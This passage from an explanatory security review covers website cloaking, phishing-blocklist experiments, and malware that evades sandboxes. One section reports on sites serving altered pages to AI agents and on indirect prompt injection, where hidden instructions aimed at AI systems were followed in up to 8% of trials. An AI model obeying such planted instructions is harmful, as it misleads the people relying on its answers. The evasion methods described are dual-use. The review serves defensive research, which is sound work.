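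The profiles were also hard to do without. The system worked acceptably after the researchers removed both the phone on a mobile network and the comparison of text and code, but removing anything more doubled the share of cloaked pages it missed. False alarms stayed fairly low until the researchers had reduced the system to a phone browser, a desktop browser and an imitation of Google's crawler, and doubled if they simplified it further. They advised operators to repeat this test regularly, because the smallest workable setup would grow as better cloaking spread.

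Many false alarms came from pages that changed before the system had finished its visits, which had no time limit. Others came from failed connections, or from security services that made some visitors wait at a "checking your browser" page. A few alarms were correct, because popular sites on the honest list were carrying cloaked ads, probably without their owners' knowledge.

The misses came more from badly run shops than from clever cloaking. Counterfeit storefronts often returned random errors, so a page could vary as much between two visits by the same profile as between a crawler and a user. Scaling then hid the difference between crawler and user. Some shops had already closed, and many others did not cloak, although the training data labelled them as cloaked. Invernizzi and colleagues therefore expected both real error rates to be lower than measured.

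Security services that block automated visitors are now a bigger problem for cloaking detectors. Gundelach, Mühlhauser and Herrmann (2026) visited 10,000 popular sites with four browser set-ups for *Detecting Bot Detection*. Sites blocked one common automated browser on 15% of visits and the other three on 7%, and bot detection accounted for 82% of the blocks. Both rates are far higher than a false positive rate of 0.9%, so a detector that treated every block page as a sign of cloaking would wrongly flag hundreds of honest sites.

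Ignoring block pages isn't safe either, because some of them hide cloaked content. In 2016, about 14% of cloaked search results showed crawlers an error instead of an innocent page. A careful crawler operator has to find out who is blocking the crawler and why, but past studies offer little guidance. Gundelach and colleagues reviewed 81 studies that crawled the web with automated browsers between 2020 and 2025, and 83% didn't discuss blocking.

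### From alarms to prevalence

After testing the detector, Invernizzi and colleagues ran it on 135,577 unlabelled addresses. Most were Google search results for luxury brands. The other 20,506 were Google ads for weight-loss products and popular apps, aimed at phone users. The detector flagged 11.7% of the search results and 4.9% of the ads.

These are rates of alarms, and the detector's known errors make it possible to estimate how much cloaking lay behind them. If p is the true share of cloaked pages, then

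share flagged = p × true positive rate + (1 − p) × false positive rate,

which rearranges to

p = (share flagged − false positive rate) ÷ (true positive rate − false positive rate).

This gives (0.117 − 0.009) ÷ (0.82 − 0.009), or 13.3%, for the search results. The ads figure stays at 4.9% because the errors nearly cancel out. Among 10,000 ads, 490 of them cloaked, the detector would miss about 88 and wrongly flag about 86.

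The correction assumes that the detector makes errors at the same rates on new pages as on the labelled ones. This is reasonable for the search results, which came from the same luxury trade as the labelled storefronts, but less safe for the ads. About 61% of the cloaked ads altered the page in place and about a quarter redirected the visitor, whereas redirects were far more common among cloaked search results. A detector trained on storefronts in search results might well do worse on ads. The table shows how much the estimates would change if the error rates were different; the rates below the first row are invented.

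| True positive rate | False positive rate | Search results cloaked | Ads cloaked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 82% | 0.9% | 13.3% | 4.9% |
| 82% | 0% | 14.3% | 6.0% |
| 82% | 2% | 12.1% | 3.6% |
| 60% | 0.9% | 18.3% | 6.8% |

Cloaking was common in these markets under any of the assumptions, but the estimate for ads could easily be off by a third.

These figures can't be converted into rates for all of Google, because the researchers deliberately searched where they expected abuse. They also assumed that Google had already removed the cruder cloakers. They didn't track whether Google later took down the pages they found, so they didn't claim that Google had missed them. Comparing the 11.7% with the 9.4% from 2011 doesn't establish that cloaking grew, because one figure concerns handbags and the other pills, and the detectors were different.

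### Real users as the second view

Eight of the 11 profiles imitate ordinary users, but a cloaker can learn to recognise an imitation. Invernizzi and colleagues therefore proposed getting the second view from real users' browsers, since a scam has to reach real users.

In one version of the proposal, the search engine computes a short summary, called a digest, of each page its crawler sees and attaches it to the page's link. When a user clicks the link, the browser computes a digest of the page it receives and warns the user if the two digests are very different. The browser compares them on the user's machine, so most browsing doesn't have to be reported to anyone.

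The obvious weakness is that the crawler's copy may be out of date. If a news site had changed completely since the crawler's last visit, every reader would get a warning about an uncloaked page. Invernizzi and colleagues suggest allowing larger differences for such sites, or having the crawler fetch the page again before the warning appears. False warnings would still be a serious problem at this scale. If, hypothetically, one click in 1,000 led to a cloaked page, a browser with the 2016 detector's error rates would raise about 11 false warnings for each real one.

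The other version moves the decision to the search engine. Browsers anonymously send in digests of the pages they receive, and the search engine fetches a page again whenever a digest doesn't match its own copy. If the mismatch remains, the engine can remove the link for everyone. Fetching the page again deals with stale copies, but the digests create a privacy problem. The search engine already has a record of which link the user clicked, but the digest must not reveal what the page displayed after the user signed in.

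It also invites false reports, since someone could send forged digests to get a competitor's page removed. Invernizzi and colleagues would limit how many reports each browser can send and let the majority decide, assuming that honest users outnumber dishonest ones. They concede that this works poorly for rarely visited pages, where there may be no clear majority. Majority voting would also work poorly against a site that shows its scam to only a small fraction of visitors, because most honest reports would then match the crawler's copy.

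Google already held a patent on this kind of client-assisted detection in 2011, but Wang and colleagues had seen no sign of it in use. Stale copies are now a problem for AI search services as well as search engines. *Fetch, Read, Reuse* (2026) measured how these services retrieve pages and found that they reuse stored copies, so users can't see how old an answer is. Anyone comparing such an answer with the live page would have to work out whether the site had deceived the AI service or had changed since the copy was stored.

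### Cloaked advertising in 2025 and 2026

In *1Campaign*, Kelley (2026) describes a cloaking service, still being sold, that the security company Varonis uncovered. It gets malicious ads past Google's screening and keeps security researchers away from the phishing pages and cryptocurrency thefts behind them. According to VPNCentral's *1Campaign Cloaking Service Powers Malicious Google Ads Evading Detection for Years*, one campaign let 10 of its 1,676 visitors (0.6%) through to the harmful page.

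This second-hand figure comes from a single campaign and can't be generalised, but it suggests how selective a modern cloaker can be. If the service had picked its 10 visitors at random, an inspector would have needed about 116 visits for an even chance of seeing the harmful page. But the service scores visitors on how genuine they seem, so an inspector who looks suspicious could visit a thousand times without seeing it. Invernizzi and colleagues predicted in 2016 that cloakers would become more selective and lose customers as a result. Whether this campaign lost customers this way is unclear, because we don't know how many of the 1,666 rejected visitors were real people.

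Newsday reports that Google said it blocked or removed 8.3 billion ads in 2025, up from 5.1 billion the year before, and that 602 million of the 2025 ads broke the rules most closely associated with scams. Courington (2026), writing for Google in *6 tips to stay safe online and spot modern advertising scams*, says the company blocked over 99% of policy-violating ads before anyone saw them.

That percentage can't be a true positive rate. Google can count only the violations it eventually discovers, and a cloaked ad that fools the reviewers for as long as it runs counts as an acceptable ad. Even on Google's own terms, 1% of 8.3 billion would be 83 million ads. VAB, a trade group that promotes television advertising and so has an interest in the matter, complained that Google doesn't report how long scam ads ran or how many people saw them, according to MediaPost's *Google Is Not As Safe A Place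 To Advertise As TV* (2026). An outsider would need those figures, and Wang and colleagues had to estimate the equivalent for search by repeating their queries for months.

Google's AI models now also use the age of an advertiser's account, its behaviour and the patterns across its campaigns, according to MediaPost's *Google Used AI To Help It Block 8.3B Malicious Ads*. Search Engine Journal describes a Google model that evaluates the whole advertiser, partly because a dishonest one can hide one or two malicious images among thousands of innocent ones. This approach makes sense against cloaking because an account's history is much harder to swap for each visitor than a web page. However, mistakes are more serious, since a false positive affects a business rather than just one ad.

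Researchers from New York University and Radboud University searched 188,000 software-related ads from Google's public archive for deceptive ones, such as fake virus warnings. They found thousands, according to NYU Tandon's *Thousands of Deceptive Ads Evade Google's Safeguards, Study Finds*. Reporting an ad often failed to stop it or the website behind it, according to Help Net Security's *Scareware ads keep running on Google’s transparency tool, even after they’re reported*. The deception was visible in the ads themselves, so the study doesn't measure cloaking. It does suggest that better detection alone won't remove scam ads if a platform is slow to act on the ones it already knows about.

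App stores face a form of cloaking in which the content changes over time. Saleh (2026), in *Fake Apps Bypass Apple App Review, Then Rank First as Apple Ads*, counted 19 apps in 12 days that looked like harmless tools when Apple reviewed them. A remote switch later turned them into imitations of Meta's advertising manager, and paid ads placed two of them above the real app. Fetching such an app under 11 identities on the day of review would have returned 11 identical copies, so a reviewer has to check the app again after approval to catch the change.

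Other fraud on phones comes through ads in ordinary apps. *When Ad Networks Misbehave* (2026) examined about 33,000 Android apps from Chinese app stores for fraudulent splash ads, the full-screen ads shown when an app opens. Its automated test system simulated the movements and habits of a real phone user. The study traced the fraud to components that advertising networks control inside the apps.

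Regulators have concentrated on who places the ads. In December 2026 the European Union issued preliminary findings that Meta had done too little about scam ads on Facebook and Instagram. The EU wants better checks on advertisers' identities and easier reporting (Abdullahi, 2026, *EU Says Meta Failed to Curb Scam Ads on Facebook and Instagram*). Neither measure requires an inspector to see the cloaked page. None of these removal counts, archive searches or legal findings gives a current equivalent of the 4.9% from 2016, and the rate of cloaking in advertising today could be well above or below that figure.

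### Pages that only AI agents see

AI agents and chatbots now fetch web pages for people. In October 2025 the security company SPLX showed in controlled experiments that a site could recognise AI crawlers and serve them altered content, which the AI system might then repeat as fact. The Hacker News (2025) compared this with search-engine cloaking. The two are closely similar, but here the altered content targets the AI system that fetches it, and the person who relies on the system's answer may never open the page.

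Sites can tell agents apart from people under test conditions. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) recorded visits by six agent frameworks, ordinary crawlers and human volunteers to a test site. Its classifier separated the three groups with 100% accuracy, using a combination of features because no single one was enough. This shows that ordinary agents do little to hide what they are, but a result from one test site is weak evidence about agents that are trying to pass as people.

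A detector could look for such pages by the usual method, fetching each one as a person and as an agent, but the two versions often differ for innocent reasons. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) reports that between July 2025 and January 2026, nearly seven times as many websites blocked AI crawlers as blocked traditional search crawlers. An agent that gets in may still load different material by clicking on a cookie notice, an effect that *Beyond the Landing Page* (2026) set out to measure on live sites.

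It is also unclear which identity the detector should use. *Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens* (2026) planted unique markers on test sites to trace how chatbots obtain pages. Some chatbots fetched pages under their declared names, some used generic browser identities, and many seemed to rely on search engines' copies. A site that altered its page only for visitors with a declared AI identity would therefore deceive only some chatbots.

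In the largest relevant field study, *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses for instructions aimed at AI systems. Including results from two specialised search services, they confirmed 15,387 cases on 11,722 pages. About 70% were in parts of the page that a browser doesn't display. Every visitor received the same page, so this was hidden text rather than cloaking.

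Such instructions were rare and not very effective. In the general web collection, they appeared on 285 of 24.8 million hosts, or about one in 87,000. Khodayari and colleagues tested 13 models, which followed the instructions in at most 8% of trials, and in about 1% or fewer when the page kept its original structure. Site owners had written some of the instructions to protect their content or expose bots, rather than as attacks.

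Khodayari and colleagues describe cloaking-style defences against agents as recent and "not yet widely adopted", but their data couldn't have revealed many such cases. The 1.2 billion addresses came from Common Crawl, a public archive that one crawler collects. A site that kept a special page for a particular company's agent would have shown that crawler the ordinary page. To estimate how many sites do this, researchers would need a comparison like the 2016 one that adds AI agents to the profiles and counts blocked visits separately from altered pages.

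## Experiments on phishing blocklists and crawlers

Researchers who study cloaking in the field can count the pages that a detector flagged, but not the ones it missed. They can get around this by planting harmless copies of harmful sites and watching how the defences respond. They know how many sites they planted and what cloaking each one uses, so they can count every miss.

The main tests of cloaking that use planted sites concern phishing, in which a fake page, often a copy of a bank's login page, collects passwords and card numbers. Browsers defend against phishing with blocklists of known phishing addresses. When someone reports a suspicious address, the blocklist's operator sends a crawler to check the page. If the crawler finds phishing, browsers that use the list show a warning instead of the page. A site that recognises the crawler can send it an error message and stay off the list.

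Earlier studies of blocklists drew on feeds of reported phishing sites. A site that cloaked well enough to go unnoticed would never have entered those feeds, so the studies were likely to miss the most successful cloakers.

### PhishFarm

In *PhishFarm*, Oest, Safaei and colleagues (2019) ran what they believed was the first controlled test of how well cloaking evades blocklists. With PayPal's permission, they set up 2,380 copies of its login page, each on its own .com domain. The forms transmitted no passwords, and the team gave the addresses only to anti-phishing organizations.

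In mid-2017 the researchers reported 40 sites to each of ten organizations, including Google, Microsoft, PayPal itself and the Anti-Phishing Working Group (APWG), an industry clearing house for phishing reports. In mid-2018 they reported 396 new sites to each of five of those organizations. A sixth of the 2018 sites had no cloaking. The rest filtered visitors by device, location, resemblance to a known security crawler, or ability to run scripts.

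For 72 hours after each report, the team's computers opened the site in every major desktop browser at least once every ten minutes and checked for a warning. The sites showed these computers a blank page so that the monitoring wouldn't alert a blocklist. The larger round produced these counts.

| | Cloaked sites | Uncloaked sites |
|---|---|---|
| Sites the team reported | 1,650 | 330 |
| Sites a crawler tried to fetch | 1,333 | 271 |
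| Sites where a crawler got the phishing page | 818 | 264 |
| Sites that at least one browser blocked | 306 | 134 |
| Average time to the first block | 238 minutes | 126 minutes |

Among the sites that a crawler tried to fetch, Oest and colleagues found that crawlers got the phishing page from 61.4% of the cloaked sites and 97.4% of the uncloaked ones, and that browsers blocked 23.0% of the cloaked sites and 49.4% of the uncloaked ones.

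The paper's abstract says that cloaking reduced the likelihood of blocking by over 55%, while Oest and colleagues give the figure as 55% on a poster about the study. Both must mean a relative reduction, because 49.4% and 23.0% differ by only 26.4 percentage points. The counts give a slightly smaller reduction, of 53% among sites that a crawler tried to fetch and 54% among all the sites reported. Adding the 2017 round doesn't close the gap, because the reduction in that round was only 49%. Doupé, one of the researchers, said in a later talk, *Wild Wild Phish*, that cloaking had halved the chance of a block, which fits the counts better.

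Phishing sites escaped blocking at three stages. Crawlers did not visit nearly a fifth of the sites in each group, so cloaking made little difference at that stage. The groups differed most when crawlers tried to fetch the page, because the cloaked sites turned many of them away. Even after a crawler had retrieved the phishing page, browsers blocked only about half of the uncloaked sites and little more than a third of the cloaked ones.

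The average times exclude sites that no browser blocked. About 81% of the cloaked sites stayed unblocked for the full three days, so the 238-minute average greatly understates how long cloaked sites typically lasted.

The effect of each kind of cloaking depended heavily on who received the report. The table shows the share of sites that at least one browser blocked, and each figure is based on 66 sites.

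| What the site checked | Reported to Google | Reported to APWG | Reported to PayPal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 97% | 58% | 17% |
| Device (phones only) | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Location (US desktops only) | 3% | 34% | 17% |
| Location (non-US desktops only) | 95% | 0% | 8% |
| Known security crawlers | 11% | 80% | 29% |
| Ability to run scripts | 71% | 0% | 18% |

Google's two location results differ so much because its crawler almost always made its first visit from outside the United States and gave up if that visit failed. The crawler seems to have been more of a problem than the classifier. When the team reported similar US-only sites to APWG, browsers that used Google's own blocklist later blocked about a third of them. Oest and colleagues concluded that the five organisations together could have overcome every kind of cloaking tested except phone-only cloaking. Sharing results would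 have worked much like cross-view comparison, because each organisation's crawler would have visited under another identity.

Microsoft blocked 36% of the sites that turned away known security crawlers and 45% of those that required scripts, but only 21% of the uncloaked sites. Oest and colleagues suggest that Microsoft may have treated cloaking as a sign of phishing. If so, some cloaking made a site more likely to be blocked, although Microsoft blocked almost none of the sites that cloaked by device or location.

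Real phishing might be easier to catch than the test sites were, because the team sent only one report per site and no spam, while a real campaign messages many people and leaves more evidence. The choice of PayPal, however, may have made the test sites easier to catch. Peng, Yang and colleagues (2019) planted imitations of PayPal and of the US tax agency, the IRS, to test VirusTotal, a service that collects verdicts from many security vendors. More than ten vendors recognised the PayPal sites on the first scan, but none of the 68 vendors recognised the IRS sites through VirusTotal's scanning service alone. Blocklists might therefore miss more imitations of less familiar targets.

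Experiments that plant only phishing sites also cannot measure false positive rates, which would require planting or collecting harmless sites too. PhishFarm included no harmless sites because an earlier study had found that blocklists almost never flagged legitimate pages.

### What changed after disclosure

Between the two rounds, the researchers reported their findings to PayPal, Google, Microsoft, Apple, Mozilla and APWG. By mid-2018, reports to APWG led to blocks on sites that filtered by US location or turned away known crawlers, and PayPal's system could handle the sites that required scripts. Crawler traffic to cloaked sites had grown by 45% relative to traffic to uncloaked ones.

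Yet browsers blocked a smaller share of sites in the second round. Among sites that a crawler tried to fetch, the share fell from 42% to 23% for cloaked sites and from 82% to 49% for uncloaked ones. This doesn't show that the defences had deteriorated, because the addresses also changed. Some addresses in the first round contained PayPal's name or other deceptive words, and Microsoft's browsers often warned about those before any crawler had visited. Addresses in the second round used random English words, so the defences had to rely on the page's content.

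The most important repair was to phishing warnings on phones. Chrome and Safari for phones showed no warnings in either round of tests, even for sites their desktop versions blocked, and Firefox for phones had stopped showing them by the second round. The fault came from Google's switch to a new data-saving system for phones. Mozilla and Google fixed the fault in September 2018, more than a year after the first test. Google also began catching phone-only phishing sites, which the researchers confirmed by setting up more of them.

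### Repeating the test

In *PhishTime*, Oest, Safaei and colleagues (2020) planted another 2,862 sites in six rounds over nine months, starting in May 2019. In most of the experiments, they reported each site to several bodies at once. They criticised PhishFarm for reporting each batch to only one body, because this made a blocklist that failed to recognise a phishing page look the same as one that had never received a report of it. PhishFarm had therefore underestimated how quickly the defences worked, particularly against uncloaked sites.

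Blocklists had become much better at catching uncloaked phishing sites. In five of the six rounds, Google's and Microsoft's desktop lists caught all or nearly all of them. Using a single kind of cloaking no longer helped much. Google's desktop list caught every phone-only site and 88% of those that required scripts, typically in about an hour.

However, Chrome and Safari for phones still blocked none of the phone-only sites. Blocking all of them on desktop protected no one, because victims could open those sites only on a phone. Google acknowledged the gap and was working on it when the paper appeared.

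Phishing sites evaded blocking better when they combined techniques. When sites used both cloaking and redirecting links, the typical time before Google's desktop list blocked them rose to nearly three hours, and the list caught 84% to 89% of them. Oest and colleagues considered combinations a far greater threat than individual kinds of cloaking.

To decide what else to test, the team had watched 4,393 real addresses that imitated PayPal. Blocklists failed to stop 183 of them promptly, and no desktop or mobile browser had blocked 96 of those by the time they went offline. Eight of the 96 showed the phishing page only after the visitor did something that a person would do but a simple crawler would not.

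The team built six batches of sites that waited for a human action. Google's and Opera's lists caught none of them. Microsoft's list caught none in five of the batches and 43% of the other, but only because it mistook some disguised code for malware. In the same round, Google and Microsoft caught every site in a comparison batch whose only evasion was to block known crawlers. CrawlPhish, a later project, set up 150 sites using several kinds of cloaking that run in the visitor's browser. According to Doupé, Chrome and Opera blocked none of them and Microsoft Edge blocked 21.

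Repeating the test also exposed a temporary failure. In September 2019, Google's desktop coverage of uncloaked sites dropped from 100% to 65%, and Microsoft's dropped to 61%. The researchers found that the crawler behind PayPal's reporting system had stopped visiting most of the sites reported to it, which they believed was a main cause of the drop. PayPal fixed the fault, and coverage recovered in the next round. A single test would have either made the blocklists look much weaker than usual, as in September, or missed how much they depended on one company's crawler, as in July.

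The most encouraging result was that Google blocked far more sites when reports included evidence. The team took 108 sites that admitted only US visitors and reported half of them to Google by address alone. They reported the rest with a browser tool that also sends a screenshot, the page's code and other details of the visit. Google blocked 20.4% of the first group and 90.7% of the second. Reports with evidence took longer to work, with a median of about ten hours compared with 38 minutes for plain reports, but within five hours they had led to as many blocks as the plain reports ever did.

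This was one trial with 54 sites in each group, but the difference is too large to be due to chance. A screenshot shows what the victim saw even if the blocklist's crawler can't get the page. Oest and colleagues also argue that evidence makes false reports easier to filter out, because a consistent set of details is harder to fake than an address.

APWG's *Phish Farm Block List Latency Monitoring* proposes running planted tests as a permanent service. It argues that this is urgent because a cloaking method that works for a few gangs can quickly become universal.

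### How common cloaking is

Planted tests measure how well cloaking works but not how many phishers use it. *CrawlPhish* (Zhang, Oest and colleagues, 2021) analysed 112,005 phishing sites that people or companies had reported in 2018 and 2019. It counted only cloaking that runs in the visitor's browser. Sites that cloak this way send the code to the visitor, so an analyst can examine it even if the browser displays only an innocent page.

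CrawlPhish forced each site's scripts down every possible path, took a screenshot of each result and compared them. It found cloaking on 35,067 sites, or 31.3% of the sites it examined. The share rose from 23.32% in 2018 to 33.70% in 2019. The false positive rate was 1.45% and the false negative rate was 1.75%. Correcting for these errors would lower the overall share to about 30.8%.

The sample is a bigger source of uncertainty than the errors, because all the sites came from a feed of reported phishing. Zhang and colleagues also tested the techniques on volunteers and found that the techniques generally didn't deter visitors. Phishers therefore lost few victims by using them, which may help explain the rise.

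Studies of phishing kits, the ready-made packages criminals use to set up sites, report much higher rates. *PhishParrot* (Nakano, Koide and Chiba, 2025) reports that a 2022 study of a system called SPARTACUS found cloaking in 2,831 of 2,933 kits (96.52%). *An Analysis of Architectural and Operational Dynamics of Phishkits in the Wild* (Ousat, Tofighi and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,300 kits from 2020 to 2023 and found no evasion in 284 (21.8%), so about 78% used some. Of the 1,300 kits, 600 (46.1%) turned away visitors from listed network addresses.

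The figures of 34%, 78% and 97% do not establish a trend or show that most kits' cloaking goes unused, because a kit counts once whether criminals use it for one site or ten thousand. If nine kits out of ten include cloaking but the tenth runs 70 of every 100 phishing sites, then 90% of kits cloak and only 30% of sites do.

The studies also measured different things. A kit contains the code that runs on the phisher's server, including any that checks each visitor's address before sending anything. CrawlPhish didn't count that kind of cloaking, so a site could use it and still be counted among the 66% without cloaking in 2019. A kit may also contain cloaking that its user has switched off. The two kit studies drew on different collections too, and Ousat and colleagues warn that their collection may be missing the most sophisticated kits.

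These rates don't measure harm. PhishTime cites earlier work showing that a small fraction of phishing addresses does most of the damage. If the sites at those addresses cloak more often than other phishing sites, cloaked sites do a larger share of the damage than their number suggests.

Many kits are easier to deal with than the high percentages suggest. Ousat and colleagues found nearly the same address list in 126 kits (9.6%), so a crawler that gets past one copy should get past the others. The evasion code in general also changed little over the years.

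### Choosing an identity for each site

Phishers can easily recognise a crawler with one fixed identity, and trying every combination of browser, country and network on every site would be slow. So PhishParrot tries to choose a suitable identity for each suspicious web address.

PhishParrot first makes an ordinary visit and records the site's domain registration, certificates, network responses and page structure. It then searches a database for similar past sites, and gives a language model up to five cases in which a crawler reached the phishing page and five in which it failed. The model suggests a browser, a country and a type of network for a second visit. PhishParrot makes that visit and passes the page to a separate phishing detector.

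Nakano and colleagues tested it on 32,487 suspicious addresses over three weeks in March 2025. They compared it with a fixed crawler in a US data centre and with one that picked a random identity from 510 combinations. These are the results with the best of three phishing detectors.

| Crawler | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| PhishParrot | 95.0% | 10.4% |
| Random identity | 68.0% | 41.9% |
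| Fixed identity | 61.9% | 47.6% |

The "33.8%" improvement in the abstract is a gain of 33.8 percentage points in accuracy over the fixed crawler. The version in the table used a small language model, GPT-4o mini, which cost about $0.002 per address. The whole process averaged about 17 seconds across the three detectors.

Cloaking can't account for all of this gain. It should make the detector miss phishing, but it doesn't explain why the detector flagged nearly half of the harmless addresses with the fixed crawler. Something else was wrong with the baseline results, and Nakano and colleagues don't say what. The rise in the true positive rate is better evidence that PhishParrot gets past cloaking, but the same unknown problem may have affected that figure.

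The labels used to evaluate PhishParrot are another weakness. Nakano and colleagues counted an address as phishing if at least five of VirusTotal's roughly 90 engines flagged it as malicious within a week. A phishing site flagged by fewer than five would count as harmless, and if PhishParrot caught it, that would count as a false alarm. With planted sites, the researchers would have known which ones were phishing.

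Even if the 10.4% false positive rate is accurate, the system is suitable only for addresses that are already under suspicion. Nearly half of the addresses in the test were phishing. If only 1 in 100 were phishing, about 8% of alarms would be correct. Nakano and colleagues recommend using the system selectively, though mainly because of the extra time it takes.

The language model suggested 91 different profiles, but the five most common accounted for 70% of the addresses, and more than half of its suggestions used a home connection in Japan. A crawler that always used a Japanese home connection might have achieved much of the gain without a language model, but the researchers didn't test such a crawler.

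The experiments also didn't test phishers who adapt to the crawler. PhishParrot uses what similar sites accepted before to predict what a site will accept, so a phisher who changes both the site and its filter makes the old cases less useful. The system updates itself by adding cases in which it reached a phishing page that both baseline crawlers missed. A site that hides its phishing page from PhishParrot adds no such case, so the system would need a success from another source before it could adapt.

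A phishing site still has to admit its victims, which limits how it can filter visitors. If it targets ordinary Japanese phone users, it can't turn away everyone who looks like one. Sites that wait for a human action are harder to crawl, because a crawler that looks like a victim may still not get the phishing page. Nakano and colleagues acknowledge that some phishing sites require this kind of interaction.

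### Making users look like crawlers

Penghui Zhang, CrawlPhish's first author, and other researchers took the opposite approach with SPARTACUS, which is designed to make an ordinary user's visits resemble a security crawler's. A cloaked phishing site then hides its fake login page from the user, as it would from a blocklist's crawler. This protects the user without anyone having to identify the site as phishing, so the method could work in the first hours of an attack, before any blocklist includes the site.

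It does nothing against phishing sites that admit every visitor, but blocklists catch those sites most reliably, so the two defences complement each other.

The protection also depends on which cues the user can imitate. According to SPARTACUS study figures cited by Nakano and colleagues, about 82% of 2,421 kits checked the browser's declared identity and about 69% checked the network address. A browser can easily declare another identity, but changing the address means sending the traffic through a different network. Changing only the declared identity would have no effect on the roughly 18% of those kits that didn't check it.

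Gundelach and colleagues found that some honest websites also block automated visitors. A user's disguise could trigger the same defences, and the user would then lose access to some legitimate pages. A disguise mild enough to avoid this might also fail to trigger a phisher's filter.

Phishers would have little reason to respond if only a few people disguised themselves as crawlers. They would lose those few victims but keep the filter that protects them from blocklists. The filter would help them less as more people used the disguise. If cloaking doubles the number of people a site reaches before browsers block it, the filter would stop helping the phisher once half of the potential victims looked like crawlers. Removing the filter would then expose the site to every blocklist.

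The phisher could instead switch to a cue that the disguise doesn't cover, such as waiting for a human action. A person who believes the page is genuine will perform the action whatever the browser claims to be. In the 2019 tests with planted sites, blocklists were weakest against sites that wait for such an action, so neither a better crawler identity nor a disguise for users' browsers addresses that weakness.

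## Laboratory studies of evasive malware

A malicious program can hide from an antivirus company in much the same way that a phishing page can hide from a crawler by waiting for a click. Antivirus companies process hundreds of thousands of files a day, and they often can't analyze a file by reading its code because its author has compressed or encrypted it. So they run each file in an isolated sandbox, record what it does, and restore the sandbox to its original state before loading the next file.

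A program that behaves harmlessly in a sandbox and attacks elsewhere resembles a cloaked web page. But the program usually contains both behaviours, and a laboratory can run it as often as it likes on any machine. This gives defenders an advantage they lack when inspecting a cloaked site, which chooses its page on a server they can't examine.

Most sandboxes are virtual machines, which are simulated computers that share a real one's processor, or emulators, which imitate the processor in software as well. They are easy to reset and to run in large numbers, but they differ in small ways from an ordinary computer. Maffia, Nisi and colleagues (2021) sort the known ways of exploiting these differences into seven categories in *Longitudinal Study of the Prevalence of Malware Evasive Techniques*. These include checks for a virtual machine, checks for a debugger (a tool for pausing and examining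 a running program), measurements of the machine's resources, and delays that last longer than the sandbox's observation period.

### Comparing sandboxes with a physical machine

A program that hides its attack when it detects a simulated computer should carry out the attack on a real one. For *BareCloud*, Kirat, Vigna and Kruegel (2014) built a cluster of physical machines with no monitoring software inside. They ran each program there and in three sandboxes: an emulator, a virtual machine, and a system called Ether, whose designers had tried to make it undetectable. They then compared the program's behavior across these environments, using the same cross-view comparison that is applied to web pages.

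Leaving out the monitoring software made the machines harder for malware to recognise, but it also limited what the researchers could see. They compared the disk before and after each run and recorded network traffic from outside the machine, reasoning that a program can hardly do serious harm without leaving a lasting change or contacting another computer.

Two runs of the same program can differ for innocent reasons. The program may give its files random names, or a server it contacts may go offline between runs. Kirat and colleagues therefore installed the same software on all four systems, started each program on all of them at the same time, and made sure that the same network lookup got the same answer on every system. They also ran a program that did nothing, to see what Windows changes by itself, and ignored those changes.

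The comparison works in levels. The first level covers the kinds of thing a program changed or contacted, such as files or network addresses. The next levels cover the particular files or addresses, then what the program did to them, then the details. At each level,

similarity = entries that match ÷ all entries compared,

and the overall similarity is the average across the levels.

Suppose a program makes the same 95 file changes on two machines but also contacts five network addresses on one of them. If each run is treated as a flat list of actions, the two runs are 95% similar. The first level of this method compares only the kinds of activity, and there the runs are 50% similar because one of them has no network activity. The method therefore gives more weight to the five network contacts, which may be the whole attack.

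The distance between two runs is 1 minus their similarity. If d₁, d₂ and d₃ are the distances between the physical machine and the three sandboxes, then

deviation score = √((d₁² + d₂² + d₃²) ÷ 3).

Kirat and colleagues tested the score on 111 malicious programs that they had confirmed by hand to be evasive and 119 that were not. With a threshold of 0.84, it caught 40.2% of the evasive programs and raised no false alarms. With a threshold of 0.70, it caught more than half, and over 98% of the alarms were correct. Comparing flat lists instead gave at most 88.5% correct alarms at any threshold.

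The stricter threshold missed so many evasive programs partly because of the formula. A program that completely evaded two sandboxes but behaved in the third exactly as it did on the physical machine would score √(2/3), or about 0.82, and escape detection.

The absence of false alarms is also weaker evidence than it looks. The researchers chose the threshold using the same programs they tested it on, and no false alarms among 119 programs is consistent with a false positive rate of up to about 2.5%. This uncertainty matters for their larger experiment, in which they ran 110,005 programs collected over four months from July 2013 and flagged 5,835, or 5.3%. They had no independent labels for these programs, so they couldn't tell how many of the alarms were correct.

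The correction for known error rates, used earlier for cloaked search results, puts the share of evasive programs at about 13% if the detector caught 40.2% of them and raised no false alarms. If its false positive rate was instead 2.5%, the share was only about 7%, and 44% of the alarms were wrong. Neither estimate applies to malware in general, because the researchers selected programs partly by how active they had been in the emulator.

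Of the flagged programs, 2,530 made lasting changes on the physical machine but in none of the three sandboxes. Comparing the sandboxes only with one another would have missed these programs. Despite Ether's design, more of the flagged programs evaded it than evaded the virtual machine. About 78% evaded Ether, compared with 61% for the virtual machine and 85% for the emulator.

### Machines that nobody has used

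A sandbox on a physical machine can still look very different from a computer in everyday use. Operators reset a sandbox after each run, which erases the traces that build up over months of ordinary use, such as browsing history. In *Spotless Sandboxes*, Miramirkhani, Appini and colleagues (2017) tested whether the absence of these traces was enough to identify a sandbox.

The researchers chose 44 measures of a computer's past use, mostly simple counts that disclosed nothing private. Volunteers and paid participants in 35 countries ran a harmless program that collected these measures from 270 computers. The researchers also submitted the program to public malware-analysis services, and it sent back data from 98 sandbox set-ups belonging to 16 operators.

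A classifier trained on part of this data then sorted 49 sandboxes and 49 users' computers it had not seen. It was right 92.86% of the time, mistaking two sandboxes for users' computers and five users' computers for sandboxes. The test was small, and 50 of the 98 sandbox set-ups belonged to a single search engine. Since the researchers split the set-ups at random, the classifier had probably trained on sandboxes very similar to some of those in the test. It might do worse on sandboxes run by an operator that was not in its training data.

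Faking a few signs of use would not have kept the sandboxes from being detected. Miramirkhani and colleagues repeatedly removed the most informative measure and retrained the classifier, and its accuracy stayed above 90% even after 20 removals.

A sandbox's signs of use also have to match its stated age. Half of the sandboxes had a stated age of more than two years but little of the wear expected by then. The researchers' model for estimating a computer's age from its wear had an average squared error about six times as large for sandboxes as for users' computers. An operator who adds plausible traces to a machine but ignores its stated age may therefore create a new inconsistency.

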